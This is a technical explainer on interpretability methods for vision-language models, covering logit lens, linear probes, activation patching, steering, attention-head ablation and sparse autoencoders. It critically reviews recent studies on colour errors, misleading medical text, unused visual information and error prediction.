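"Blue" overtakes "yellow" by layer 22 but falls behind again by the final layer. A developer would conclude that the colour reached the final token and look for the fault in the last ten layers.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues scored each word by its highest logit among six written forms, such as "blue", "Blue" and "BLUE". In one model, BLIP-2, this improved the average rank of the correct colour in the vocabulary from 170 to about 3. They also located the crossover, the first layer at which the colour in the picture takes a stable lead over the usual colour. On average it came 36% of the way through the network in DeepSeek-Janus and 71% of the way in Qwen2-VL. An early crossover did not guarantee a reliable model. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 crossed at similar depths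 (60% and 66%), but the correct colour was ahead at the last layer for 96% of the pictures in LLaVA-OneVision and only 58% in InternVL2. Larger versions did better, and InternVL2 reached 87% at 26 billion parameters.

A high logit for "blue" in a middle layer is good evidence that the state contains something pointing to that word. A low logit is much weaker evidence that the colour is missing, because the output matrix fits the last layer and an earlier layer may hold the colour in a form that the matrix cannot decode. The lens also doesn't show which component raised or lowered a logit, or whether later layers depend on the information it decodes.

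Even at the last layer, the lens can miss the model's real answer. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the correct colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary. The lens was comparing two colours that were both unlikely to be the next word, perhaps because the answer would begin with "The". This may be why the correct colour scored higher than the other in only 58% of cases for InternVL2, although 83.6% of the model's answers were right in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures. Many of the cases the lens analysis counts as failures in InternVL2 were therefore probably not wrong answers.

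### Looking for the colour with a probe

A linear probe doesn't rely on the model's output matrix. The researcher collects hidden states from many pictures, labels each with the property of interest, and fits a simple classifier:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · h + b)))

Training adjusts only the vector a and the number b, not the VLM. The researcher then tests the probe on states it was not trained on. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a random positive example than to a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

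Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained such probes at ten depths. The AUC was already above 0.86 in every model they list 10% of the way through the language model, and it was about 0.99 or higher by the middle. The probes' confidence was also about the same whether or not the correct colour won. In InternVL2, it averaged 0.958 when the correct colour won and 0.961 when the usual colour won.

A second measure of how strongly a model encodes the colour is the distance between its states for the blue and the yellow banana:

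‖h_ℓ(blue picture) − h_ℓ(yellow picture)‖

If weak encoding caused the failures, this distance should be much smaller when the model answers with the usual colour. In the ten models, the average distance for successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance for failures. In the seven smaller models together, the distance predicted individual outcomes with an AUC of 0.528, barely better than guessing. This pooled figure is hard to interpret alone because typical distances differed up to 47-fold between models, but the comparisons within each model also suggest that distance is mostly a poor predictor. One exception was LLaVA-v1.5, whose successes had clearly larger distances (a ratio of 1.20).

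By contrast, the gap between the two logits at the last layer correlated strongly with success across the seven models (0.847, against 0.198 for encoding strength). But the study defined success as a positive gap, so a model with larger gaps will almost inevitably succeed more often. The correlation therefore adds little evidence that the colour was overridden.

The probes may also have detected features correlated with the colour, such as traces of the image editing, and not the colour itself. The researchers note that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test this better. The results still make it unlikely that the encoders missed the alteration altogether, but they are weaker evidence that the states in the failed runs contained "blue" specifically.

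### Why a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information

A probe has its own weights, so it can use information that the model ignores. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a blue banana and −1 for a yellow one, and the second is high whenever the picture shows a banana. If all later layers ignore the first number, a probe that reads it will score 100% on colour, but changing the colour will never change the model's answer. High probe accuracy therefore shows only that a simple probe can extract the information from the hidden state.

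*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports that a probe could recover whether one object was above or below another with 94% accuracy, but the VLM answered two-choice questions about this correctly only 58.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe could also decode depth, but the model was right about depth in only 30.7% of cases.

A probe may also succeed by using a correlated cue. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that probes could recover an object's usual colour from greyscale pictures, because recognising the object was enough. A probe for "yellow" could therefore do well on bananas without any visible yellow. Blue bananas avoid this problem because their colour can't be inferred from the fruit.

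Control conditions can show whether a probe relies on a shortcut. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, probes predicted from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. The researchers then trained the same probes on states from runs without the question, for instance with a text that only described the objects. Accuracy stayed at chance, so the original probes must have detected an effect of the question rather than a feature of the pictures. This control is a sound test of what a probe detects, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

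### Copying states from one picture to another

Activation patching is such an intervention. For the blue banana, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the yellow banana and store the state of each token after layer ℓ.
2. Run it on the blue banana, and at layer ℓ overwrite the states of chosen tokens with the stored ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the answer has changed.

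If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the overwritten states carried information that the answer depended on. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran this test with 100 pictures in each of nine models, at a layer they chose using the logit-lens results.

| States overwritten | Answers that changed from the pictured colour to the usual one |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
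| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The first row is the least informative result, although it looks the most impressive. When every token at a layer has its state from the yellow-banana run, all later layers receive exactly what they received in that run. The first word of the answer must therefore be the same as for the yellow banana, whichever layer the researcher picks. The 60–84% mostly reflects how often the model names both bananas correctly, and doesn't show that the diagnosed layer is special. None of the 900 patched runs changed in the other direction, which is also unsurprising.

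Overwriting only some of the tokens tests where the colour information is held. The low figures for the text tokens and the last token show that the colour had not yet reached them in a way that determined the answer, and later layers could still read it from the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL, patching the image tokens changed 57% of answers and patching everything changed 82%, so some of the colour information had already reached the text tokens. Copying only the last token, the standard technique for locating facts in text-only models, would have led to the wrong conclusion that this layer has nothing to do with the colour.

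These experiments show how a model reaches the right answer "blue", but not why it sometimes says "yellow". To study the error, one could patch in the opposite direction: take a picture of a blue banana that the model calls yellow, find a wording of the question that makes it answer "blue", and copy states from the successful run into the failed one. The layers and tokens where the copied states correct the answer would be candidates for the source of the error. This test also needs control runs to copy from, because states from another run may change the answer merely by disturbing the computation. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. It reports how much more often states from a matched picture move the scores towards that picture's answer than states from a control picture do.

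### Steering towards the colour in the picture

If the colour loses out near the crossover, strengthening it there should repair the answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this with steering in three of the smaller models. They computed a direction from 200 pairs of pictures,

d = (mean state for altered pictures) − (mean state for ordinary pictures)

and added α · d to every token while the model ran on the other 293 altered pictures. They tried several strengths α and five layers per model. For InternVL2, the best results at each layer were these:

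| Layer of InternVL2 | Change in accuracy | Net change in correct answers, out of 293 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.4 points | +10 |
| 6 | +2.4 points | +7 |
| 13 | +2.4 points | +7 |
| 19 | 0.0 points | 0 |
| 26 | +0.3 points | +1 |

The study treats layer 26 as the crossover in this experiment, although its logit-lens results put the average crossover at about layer 21. Steering did almost nothing at layer 19 or layer 26, so neither figure supports the diagnosis. It worked best at layer 3, long before "blue" overtakes "yellow".

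The researchers also steered with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal states as a few active features out of many. They strengthened the 50 features most associated with the altered pictures and weakened the 50 most associated with the ordinary ones. At InternVL2's crossover layer, this too gained at most 0.3 points. The results at each model's best layer were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy before | Linear steering: repaired / broken | Sparse autoencoder: repaired / broken |
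|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 86.0% | 6 / 2 | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2 | 83.6% | 16 / 6 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4% | 11 / 1 | 8 / 2 |

The largest gain, 3.8 points, is a net 11 more correct answers out of 293. InternVL2 started with about 48 wrong answers, so steering reduced its errors by slightly under a quarter. That is a useful gain for a method that requires no training, if it holds up.

The real gains may be smaller, because the study reports the best layer and strength on the same 293 pictures it used to compare them, and describes no separate validation set. With five layers and six non-zero strengths, the best linear steering result for each model was picked from up to 30 settings. Even in a single test, if steering changed answers at random, a split at least as uneven as 16 repaired to 6 broken would occur about 5% of the time. For the split of 14 to 3, the figure is about 1%,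 but that result was picked from even more possible settings. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* handled this better by choosing its settings on one set of examples and reporting results on another.

The blue-banana study also reports no matched control with a random direction and no accuracy on ordinary pictures. Because the direction d is an average over many altered colours, it may represent "this object has an unusual colour". In that case, adding d would help on a test where every object is unusually coloured, but it might make the model call an ordinary banana blue.

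Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the crossover shows where the decision becomes visible, and that a repair has to come earlier. This is plausible, since a stronger colour signal at layer 3 could outweigh the competing signal in later layers. But they reached this explanation after seeing the result, and the same gain would also be expected if the colour had been encoded too weakly from the start. Hase and colleagues similarly found that measuring where a fact is located in GPT-J gave almost no help in choosing where to edit it. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiment, the diagnosis suggested steering towards the picture and steering all tokens, but the layer was chosen by searching over layers.

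### Removing the heads that follow misleading text

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger case for locating a fault before repairing it. The study gave medical VLMs an image, a question and a sentence that contradicted the image. For example, an X-ray with clear signs of pneumonia might come with the remark "no cough reported", and the model then answers that there is no pneumonia. Unlike the competing signal in the blue-banana case, the contradicting sentence is part of the input, so the same question can be run with and without that sentence.

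Their method measures how far the model prefers the wrong answer:

δ = log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer)

It then copies the state of one layer at a time from the run without the misleading sentence into the run with it. The score of layer ℓ is the part of the shift that the copy undoes:

S(ℓ) = |δ_conflict − δ_clean| − |δ_patched(ℓ) − δ_clean|

Suppose δ is −2 without the sentence, +1 with it, and −1.5 after patching layer 15. The sentence shifted the preference by 3 and the patch leaves a shift of 0.5, so layer 15 scores 2.5. The researchers switched off each attention head in the highest-scoring layers, one at a time. They kept a head as a target if switching it off greatly reduced δ on misleading inputs but hardly affected accuracy on clean ones. Fewer than 1% of the heads met both conditions (six in Hulu-Med 4B, for example).

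As a control, the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the share of answers on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, that followed the misleading sentence.

| Model | Position of the sentence | No change | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Hulu-Med 4B | before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
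| InternVL3.5 4B | before the question | 21.7% | 24.0% | 7.4% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | before the answer | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | before the question | 16.2% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | before the answer | 58.0% | 58.2% | 34.0% |

Removing random heads did little or made things worse, so the choice of heads mattered. However, the random control, as described, matched only the number of heads removed, not their layers. Some of the benefit could therefore come from removing heads in the right layers, regardless of which heads in those layers were removed.

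A comparison of selection rules also raises doubt about whether heads need to be chosen by their effect on the conflict. In InternVL3.5, removing heads chosen only for being harmless to remove on clean inputs reduced errors by 14.3 points, the same as removing heads that met both conditions. In Hulu-Med 4B, removing heads chosen by the first condition alone reduced errors by only 0.3 points, against 30.3 with both. Measuring a head's effect on the conflict was thus essential in Hulu-Med 4B, but in InternVL3.5 it only reduced the share of right answers that turned wrong, from 2.3% to 0%.

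Zhu and colleagues' selection procedure excluded heads whose removal lowered accuracy on clean inputs. This is better evidence that performance on those inputs stayed intact than the evidence they present, which is the low number of right answers that turned wrong. In their tables, the number of answers that turned right minus the number that turned wrong almost exactly equals the change in the error rate on misleading inputs, so both counts seem to come from the misleading inputs.

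As a further check, the researchers used one probe to predict whether the input contained a conflict and another to predict whether that conflict would lead the model to a wrong answer. The conflict was detectable by about layers 17 to 21, three to five layers before the failure was. After the researchers removed the selected heads, the conflict probe worked as well as before, but the failure probe became much less accurate. They also used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a separate correction for each layer. It showed the wrong answer becoming more likely than the correct one between layers 18 and 25, and removing the heads prevented this change. Unlike in the blue-banana study, the probe and lens results point to the same location as the repair.

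CRAFT also examines models that give a diagnosis even though the relevant part of the image is hidden. It identifies a separate group of heads near the end of the network whose removal made the models answer "unknown" more often. For Hulu-Med 4B on the HealMed-VQA benchmark, removing these heads raised the rate of "unknown" answers from 78.4% to 98.2%. Removing random heads raised it to 86.8%, so about 42% of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed. The selected heads had a clearer advantage on SLAKE, another medical benchmark, where removing them raised the rate from 37.9% to 65.2%, compared with 45.5% for random heads.

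### How often the information is present but unused

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied how common unused information is in ordinary photographs, which, unlike the blue bananas and planted sentences, are not designed to create a conflict. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens inside a box around the object and checked how many competing words, such as other colours, ranked below the right one. A small classifier combined these scores over all layers. A second probe tested whether the object itself was detectable in the box.

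Both the object and its attribute were detectable in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be mistaken, the researchers also derived a lower limit on the true share of errors in which the model had the information:

share ≥ 1 − P(nothing found in the original) / P(nothing found after adding noise to the object)

Both probabilities refer to the questions the model got wrong. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the originals, and the reported limit of 77.5% implies that it found nothing in about 69% of the noisy versions. For Qwen, the limit was 61.0%. The formula assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the information is absent as it does after noise is added. This assumption could be wrong if the probe guesses from context, for instance by detecting "wood" because the object is a table.

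The team then increased the attention to the object's box in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the information and 12% of the others. The comparison is helpful because both groups received the same repair but had different diagnoses. However, errors with detectable information may also involve larger or clearer objects, which could be easier to correct for that reason alone. About three quarters of these errors remained, even though the researchers had directed the model's attention to the object.

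*When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the unused information to a few directions that image tokens share with text. Removing these directions made objects easier for a probe to detect in every layer of the language model and raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on POPE, the test for hallucinated objects, from 87.3 to 88.4. The best competing method, which did not use this diagnosis, reached 88.3, so although the probe detected objects clearly better, the model's answers were barely better than with that method.

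### Failing to see or failing to know

Some questions require a fact that no picture contains, such as where an insect is native. The answer can then be wrong even if the model sees and uses everything in the image. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sort such errors by asking the model further questions:

1. Does it recognise the subject? It must say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it fails, the error counts as an unknown entity.
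2. If it recognises the subject but answers the original question wrongly, does it succeed when the question includes the name? If so, the model has the fact but could not recall it from the picture.
3. If it still fails, the error counts as an unknown fact.

The analysis excluded every question that any of its four models could answer from a blank image. On the remaining 4,863 questions about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, unknown facts made up about 37% of all cases, unknown entities 9% to 23%, and facts that the model could not recall from the picture 14% to 21%. On 2,116 questions about plants and animals, unknown facts made up 51% to 64%. A better image encoder would not help with most of these errors.

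This sorting requires knowing the right answer, though not access to the model's internals. The researchers therefore trained probes to predict the type of error before the model writes anything. They scored the probes by PR-AUC, a measure suited to classes of uneven size. The score for random guessing on this measure varies by task.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
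| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether poor image quality prevents recognition | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the answer will be right | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether the model has the fact but can't recall it | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The high score for image quality is less useful than it looks because the researchers made the poor images by adding blur, noise and compression, and the probe may only detect this added degradation. The probe could barely distinguish unknown facts from facts the model could not recall, which is the distinction that matters most for choosing a repair.

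Vo and colleagues nevertheless used the predictions to choose among four fixes. GPT-5 repaired the image, named its subject, rewrote the question or supplied relevant facts. The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, for example from 30.1% to 64.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B on the questions about famous subjects.

Most of that rise probably comes from the help of a stronger model. Supplying facts accounted for the largest share in most settings. The main results don't include a control that picks repairs at random or one that supplies GPT-5's facts for every question. If always supplying those facts raised accuracy just as much, the probes would save some calls to GPT-5 but wouldn't improve the answers.

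### When the encoder does better than the whole model

Comparing a VLM with its own encoder directly tests whether the VLM wastes visual information. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Hidden in plain sight*, using six tasks that need little knowledge of the world. In three of them, one image contains a marked point and the model must choose the matching point among four in a second image. To test the encoder alone, a short program compared its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four candidates and chose the most similar one. The results below are for a VLM built on CLIP's image encoder, whose weights stayed fixed while the VLM was trained.

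| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in the same scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Which painting has the same style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Which picture shows a different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

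On most tasks, the VLM did barely better with the image than without it. Probing later stages showed that the visual information generally survived the projector and the layers of the language model. Whether it survives may depend on the task, as *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

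The comparison favours the encoder in some ways. The point-matching program received the points' positions, whereas the VLM had to find the dots and letters in the picture. For depth, the researchers trained an extra network on top of the encoder. The results show that the visual features are good enough for these tasks, but part of the gap comes from the VLM having to understand the question and locate the points.

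Fu and colleagues then tested where a repair would help most. They fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, each with 5,000 examples per task and 16.7 million trainable parameters, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks. Learning a better prompt from 1,000 examples hardly helped.

It is less clear why fine-tuning the language model worked best. Afterward, the model attended more to the marked points, which fits the diagnosis that it had not been using available visual information. It also lost much of its preference for certain answer letters, which may explain some of the gain. On the task of matching parts by function, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the correct one fell from 0.521 to 0.190, where 0 means identical. Fine-tuning the projector reduced it only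 to 0.391.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a more specific explanation for the unused information. It found that VLMs compare things much better when they have names for them, although probes find enough visual information with or without names. Teaching the models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. This training lets a model match shapes by label, but doesn't teach it to compare the visual details it had left unused.

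## Sparse features for predicting and correcting failures

Unlike a linear probe, which detects only properties that a developer has thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It breaks a model's internal state into a short list of active features. A developer can inspect these features for unexpected causes of a failure and turn them up or down. On the blue bananas, steering with an SAE did about as well as steering with a simple difference of averages. Other researchers have used SAEs to predict errors, to make a VLM decline unanswerable questions and to improve classification.

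### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to reproduce the internal states of a larger model, whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns a state x into feature activations z, and its decoder turns these back into an approximate state x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = b + Σ_j z_j d_j

The vector b is roughly the average state, and d_j is the direction that feature j adds to it. There are far more features than numbers in the state. One SAE for LLaVA-1.6, for example, has 32,768 features for states of 4,096 numbers. A layer this wide could copy the state without any feature having a clear meaning, so training also penalises activity:

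loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Many SAEs use a top-k rule instead, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In a hypothetical example, the SAE might reconstruct the state of one banana token as b + 3d_12 + 2d_407, where feature 12 responds to curved fruit and feature 407 to green surfaces.

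Training doesn't name the features, so researchers usually name one by looking at the images that activate it most. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li et al., 2025) describes a feature that was active for 29 of 30 western gulls but also for 23 of 30 mallards, so "gull" is only an approximate name. CLIP-Dissect automates the naming. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list matches each image in a collection, then gives the feature the word whose scores most resemble the feature's activations on those images. Every feature gets a name this way, even if no word on the list fits well.

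To steer, a developer replaces z_j with a chosen value a and decodes the result. Because the reconstruction is never perfect, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add the original reconstruction error back. When only one feature changes, their formula reduces to

x_new = x + (a − z_j) d_j

Steering with an SAE feature is therefore ordinary steering with a direction taken from the SAE. Leaving out the error correction can greatly reduce accuracy. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced CLIP's final image state with its reconstruction, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, fell from 56.6% to 36.3%.

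### How many features are usable

A feature with a clear name may still have little influence on the output. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested all 65,536 features of an SAE for the CLIP image encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each feature, they gave LLaVA a white image, set the feature to a high value and asked LLaVA to say in one word what the image showed. They scored steerability by how close that word was in meaning to the feature's CLIP-Dissect name, and interpretability by how well the name matched the feature's activations.

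Only 18.8% of the features scored above average on both how clearly they could be named and how well they steered the model. This figure is low partly because the cut-off was the average, and many features must fall below it. Of the clearly named features, 49% steered well, compared with 41% of the others, so a clear name is a poor guide to whether a feature can control the model. The SAE also had no feature for 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet, although it was trained on ImageNet photographs.

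To fix both problems, the researchers built a concept bottleneck SAE. They kept the 30,000 features with the best combined scores and added one new feature for each missing concept, trained to match CLIP's own scores for that concept. Average steerability on the white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. The whole rise came from discarding weak features, since the retained features average 0.252 and the new ones only 0.219. The new features widen the range of concepts a developer can look up. The main results measure only interpretability and steerability, not whether LLaVA answers more questions correctly.

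### Predicting CLIP's errors

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, used an SAE to predict when CLIP would misclassify an image. Their images came from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They added corrupted copies, for instance with blur or noise, and copies with adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to fool the model. Training had three stages:

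1. An SAE with 49,152 features learned to reconstruct the token states near the end of CLIP's image encoder.
2. With the SAE fixed, a five-layer network learned to classify each case as a correct answer or as an error on an ordinary, corrupted or attacked image. Its input was the 300 strongest features, averaged over all tokens.
3. The SAE and the network trained together on further labelled examples, so that the features themselves became better at separating correct answers from errors.

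The table shows the AUC for distinguishing correct answers from errors. ORCA-R calculates a confidence score from how well the image matches concepts chosen by people. SSL and SuperMentor are ordinary classifiers that learn to predict errors from the image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA-R (confidence score) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.605 |
| SSL (classifier) | 0.871 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
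| SuperMentor (classifier) | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| CLIP's states without an SAE | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| FailSAE without stage 3 | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| FailSAE | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

FailSAE predicted errors best on all three datasets. Its lead was smaller when it also had to identify the type of error, with 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 72.5% for SuperMentor. The comparison doesn't include the simplest confidence score, the probability CLIP assigns to its chosen class.

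Without stage 3, the method did worse than both classifiers, so FailSAE's advantage depended on using labelled failures to retrain the features that the SAE had learned from reconstruction. Stage 3 also supplied more labelled examples and adjusted a very wide encoder layer, which the version without an SAE lacks. A matched control would train a layer of the same size on the same labels, without the sparsity and reconstruction losses. The test images had the same kinds of corruption and attack as the training images, so the network may have partly learned to recognise the damage.

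Unlike an ordinary classifier, FailSAE can also show which features change when CLIP fails. Ma and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 most frequently active features were specific to a class, meaning that the images activating them most came from one or a few classes. The others responded to many classes or to a visual style.

| CLIP's result | Class-specific features | Ambiguous or style features |
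|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 297 |
| Error on an ordinary image | 586 | 414 |
| Error on a corrupted image | 616 | 384 |
| Error on an attacked image | 627 | 373 |

For example, when CLIP failed on corrupted pictures of triumphal arches, the most active features no longer included one for the underside of an arch. They instead included one whose images had a similar style but no common subject.

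This shift is associated with the failures but may not cause them. A picture that looks unusual for its class would probably activate fewer class-specific features and also be harder to classify. The measurement also used the stage 3 SAE, which was trained to make correct answers and errors look different. Repeating it with the stage 1 SAE would show how much of the shift comes from that training.

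Ma and colleagues also tried to correct errors. For attacks confined to a patch of the image, they moved a rectangular mask across the picture until the predictor indicated with high confidence that CLIP would answer correctly. This corrected 81.2% of such errors on ImageNet. The method uses only the predictor's overall output, not any named feature, so another error predictor might work too. For direct changes to features, they give only one example, in which CLIP called a truck an automobile and switching off the features associated with "automobile" corrected the answer. They don't report how often this method works or how many correct answers it would make wrong.

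### Declining unanswerable questions

Sometimes the best response to a question is to decline it. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steered LLaVA-1.6-7B towards choosing the option "Unanswerable" when the picture doesn't support any of the other answers. They started with 5,000 answerable questions and made 20,000 unanswerable ones by swapping the picture, asking about an absent object, adding a false assumption or removing the correct option. They kept the cases LLaVA handled correctly and compared the activations of each feature:

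Δ_j = (mean activation when LLaVA declined) − (mean activation when LLaVA answered)

The method uses three features with high positive differences and three with high negative ones. While LLaVA processes the prompt, it changes the state of every token at one layer:

x_new = x + g · α · (v_decline − v_answer)

Each v is the sum of three feature directions, scaled to equal length, and α is the strength. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the activity of the "decline" features on the current question, so answerable questions are steered less. The procedure adds about 1% to the running time.

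The next table gives results on UNK-VQA, a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with altered, unanswerable ones. The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low.

| Method | Correct on answerable | Correct on unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt telling LLaVA when to decline | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Declining when LLaVA doubts its own answer | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
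| Raising the logit of "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Same steering without an SAE | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Dr. No gained 17.1 points on unanswerable questions but lost 6.0 on answerable ones, about a sixth of LLaVA's original accuracy on those. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the steered model does better overall only when more than about 26% of questions are unanswerable.

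Steering with random SAE features gave a harmonic mean of 35.6%, so the choice of features mattered. It is less clear that using an SAE mattered, because the same steering without one scored 38.2%, within Dr. No's 95% confidence interval (38.0% to 39.5%). Raising the logit of "Unanswerable" by twice the amount used in the table gave 38.0% on the same test questions, so some of Dr. No's lead over this simple method comes from the size of the logit increase chosen for the table.

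A second benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. Steering lowered accuracy on the answerable versions by only about one point. It worked best when the question didn't fit the picture, raising the share of pairs handled correctly from 53.4% to 57.6%. The best method based on LLaVA's uncertainty reached 54.9%.

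When the correct option was missing, Dr. No raised the share from 24.6% to 30.2%, but declining to answer whenever LLaVA gave its answer a low probability raised it to 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that these questions require checking the list of options, because the picture and question fit together. Across all three parts of MM-UPD, Dr. No averaged 44.4%, steering without an SAE 40.3%, and the probability threshold 48.1%. The SAE therefore helped with steering somewhat on this benchmark, but a developer free to choose any method would do better with the threshold.

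### Amplifying features to improve classification

Visual Sparse Steering, the method of Chatzoudis and colleagues, strengthens whatever features are already active in an image. It multiplies their activations by γ, decodes the original and the amplified version, and adds the difference to CLIP's final image state with strength λ:

v = x̂(γz) − x̂(z) = (γ − 1) Σ_j z_j d_j

x_new = x + λv

The result is then rescaled to the original length of x. Since the sum equals x̂ − b, the formula can be rewritten with a = λ(γ − 1):

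x_new = x + a(x − b) + a(x̂ − x)

The second term moves the image away from the average image b, and the third is the SAE's reconstruction error. At the best setting for CIFAR-100, γ was 1.5 and λ was 2.1, so a was 1.05. Steering therefore roughly doubled the difference between the image and the average.

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 64.0% to 68.1% for the version of CLIP that benefited most. The two versions tested gained about 1 point on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, and 1.5 to 1.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The method requires no labels. A simple ensemble baseline did better on Tiny-ImageNet (61.4% against 58.1%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (63.7% against 64.5%) and CUB-200 (51.5% against 52.7%).

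With a perfect SAE, the third term of the rewritten formula would vanish, and the method would need only the average image state. Moving each image away from that average without an SAE might therefore work equally well, but the main comparisons don't include this matched control.

The method also needs an SAE suited to the images. With one SAE trained on three datasets, accuracy on photographs of aircraft dropped from 24.9% to 18.6%. Skipping images with a high reconstruction error prevented the loss, but this meant applying steering to almost none of the photographs.

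Chatzoudis and colleagues identify the more general problem that features that matter for reconstruction may not matter for the task. The SAE's loss rewards features that account for much of the internal state, including those for background and texture. Suppose a photograph of a bird activates a "sky" feature at 5 and a "hooked beak" feature at 1. Multiplying both by 1.5 adds 2.5 to the sky feature but only 0.5 to the beak feature, even though the beak is what identifies the species.

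Some evidence for this comes from an SAE trained with an extra loss that pulled together the features of images from the same class. As the researchers strengthened this loss, the share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 34% to 57%, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose, from 68.8% to 70.8%. This variant requires class labels during training.

The study's largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose 21.44 percentage points, from 64.0% to 85.4%, in an experiment testing how much feature selection could be improved. For each test image, the researchers used DINOv2, a separate image model, to find the 50 most similar training images. They split these into two groups by true label, subtracted one group's average features from the other's, and steered CLIP along the difference.

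This is an upper bound because the procedure uses true labels, which the basic method is meant to work without. A developer who had true labels could train an ordinary classifier on them. When CLIP's predictions replaced the true labels, the gain fell to 15.18 points.

Most of this gain also doesn't depend on the SAE. Steering with the difference between the two groups' average CLIP states gained 20.16 points with true labels and 15.01 with guessed labels. The SAE had a clearer advantage on CUB-200 with guessed labels (57.0% against 54.0%), but did worse than plain CLIP states in one Tiny-ImageNet test (73.3% against 80.4%). The gap between 4.12 and 21.44 points thus reflects information from the labels and DINOv2 as well as feature selection.

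### SAEs and simpler tools

Across the VLM experiments, SAEs had at most a modest advantage over mean-difference steering, the simpler method from the blue-banana study. None of the experiments directly compared SAEs with a linear probe. FailSAE beat a network that took CLIP's states as input without an SAE, but that network was not linear and had no comparable wide layer to train.

There is also some doubt about how much an SAE learns. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs for CLIP with SAEs that had random weights. Some trained features in two layers corresponded to clearer concepts, but many in two other layers remained ambiguous, and the difference from random features was not always sharp. In a check on Gemma 2, a text-only model, an SAE whose decoder was frozen instead of trained scored 0.669 at detecting a property with a single feature, compared with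 0.721 for a fully trained SAE. The gap was larger on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.562 against 0.720).

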